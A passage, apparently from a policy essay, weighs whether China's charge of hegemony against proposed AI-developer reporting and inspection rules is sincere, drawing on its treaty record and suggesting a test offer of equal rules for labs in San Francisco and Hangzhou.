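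The Chinese government's record on other treaties is better evidence. China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention and admits its inspectors. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but has not ratified it, and neither has the United States. Both treaties apply the same rules to every member, so the difference suggests that equal rules may not be enough for Beijing, which may also want the United States to be bound.

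Negotiators could test the sceptics' view that the charge of hegemony is only a device by making a limited offer. It might consist of a reporting duty at the same threshold for every developer, no list of excluded countries, and the same inspectors in San Francisco and Hangzhou. If Beijing rejected it as hegemonic, the sceptics' view would become much more convincing. A refusal to let inspectors into Chinese laboratories would be weaker evidence, because American companies might refuse too. No government appears to have made such an offer.
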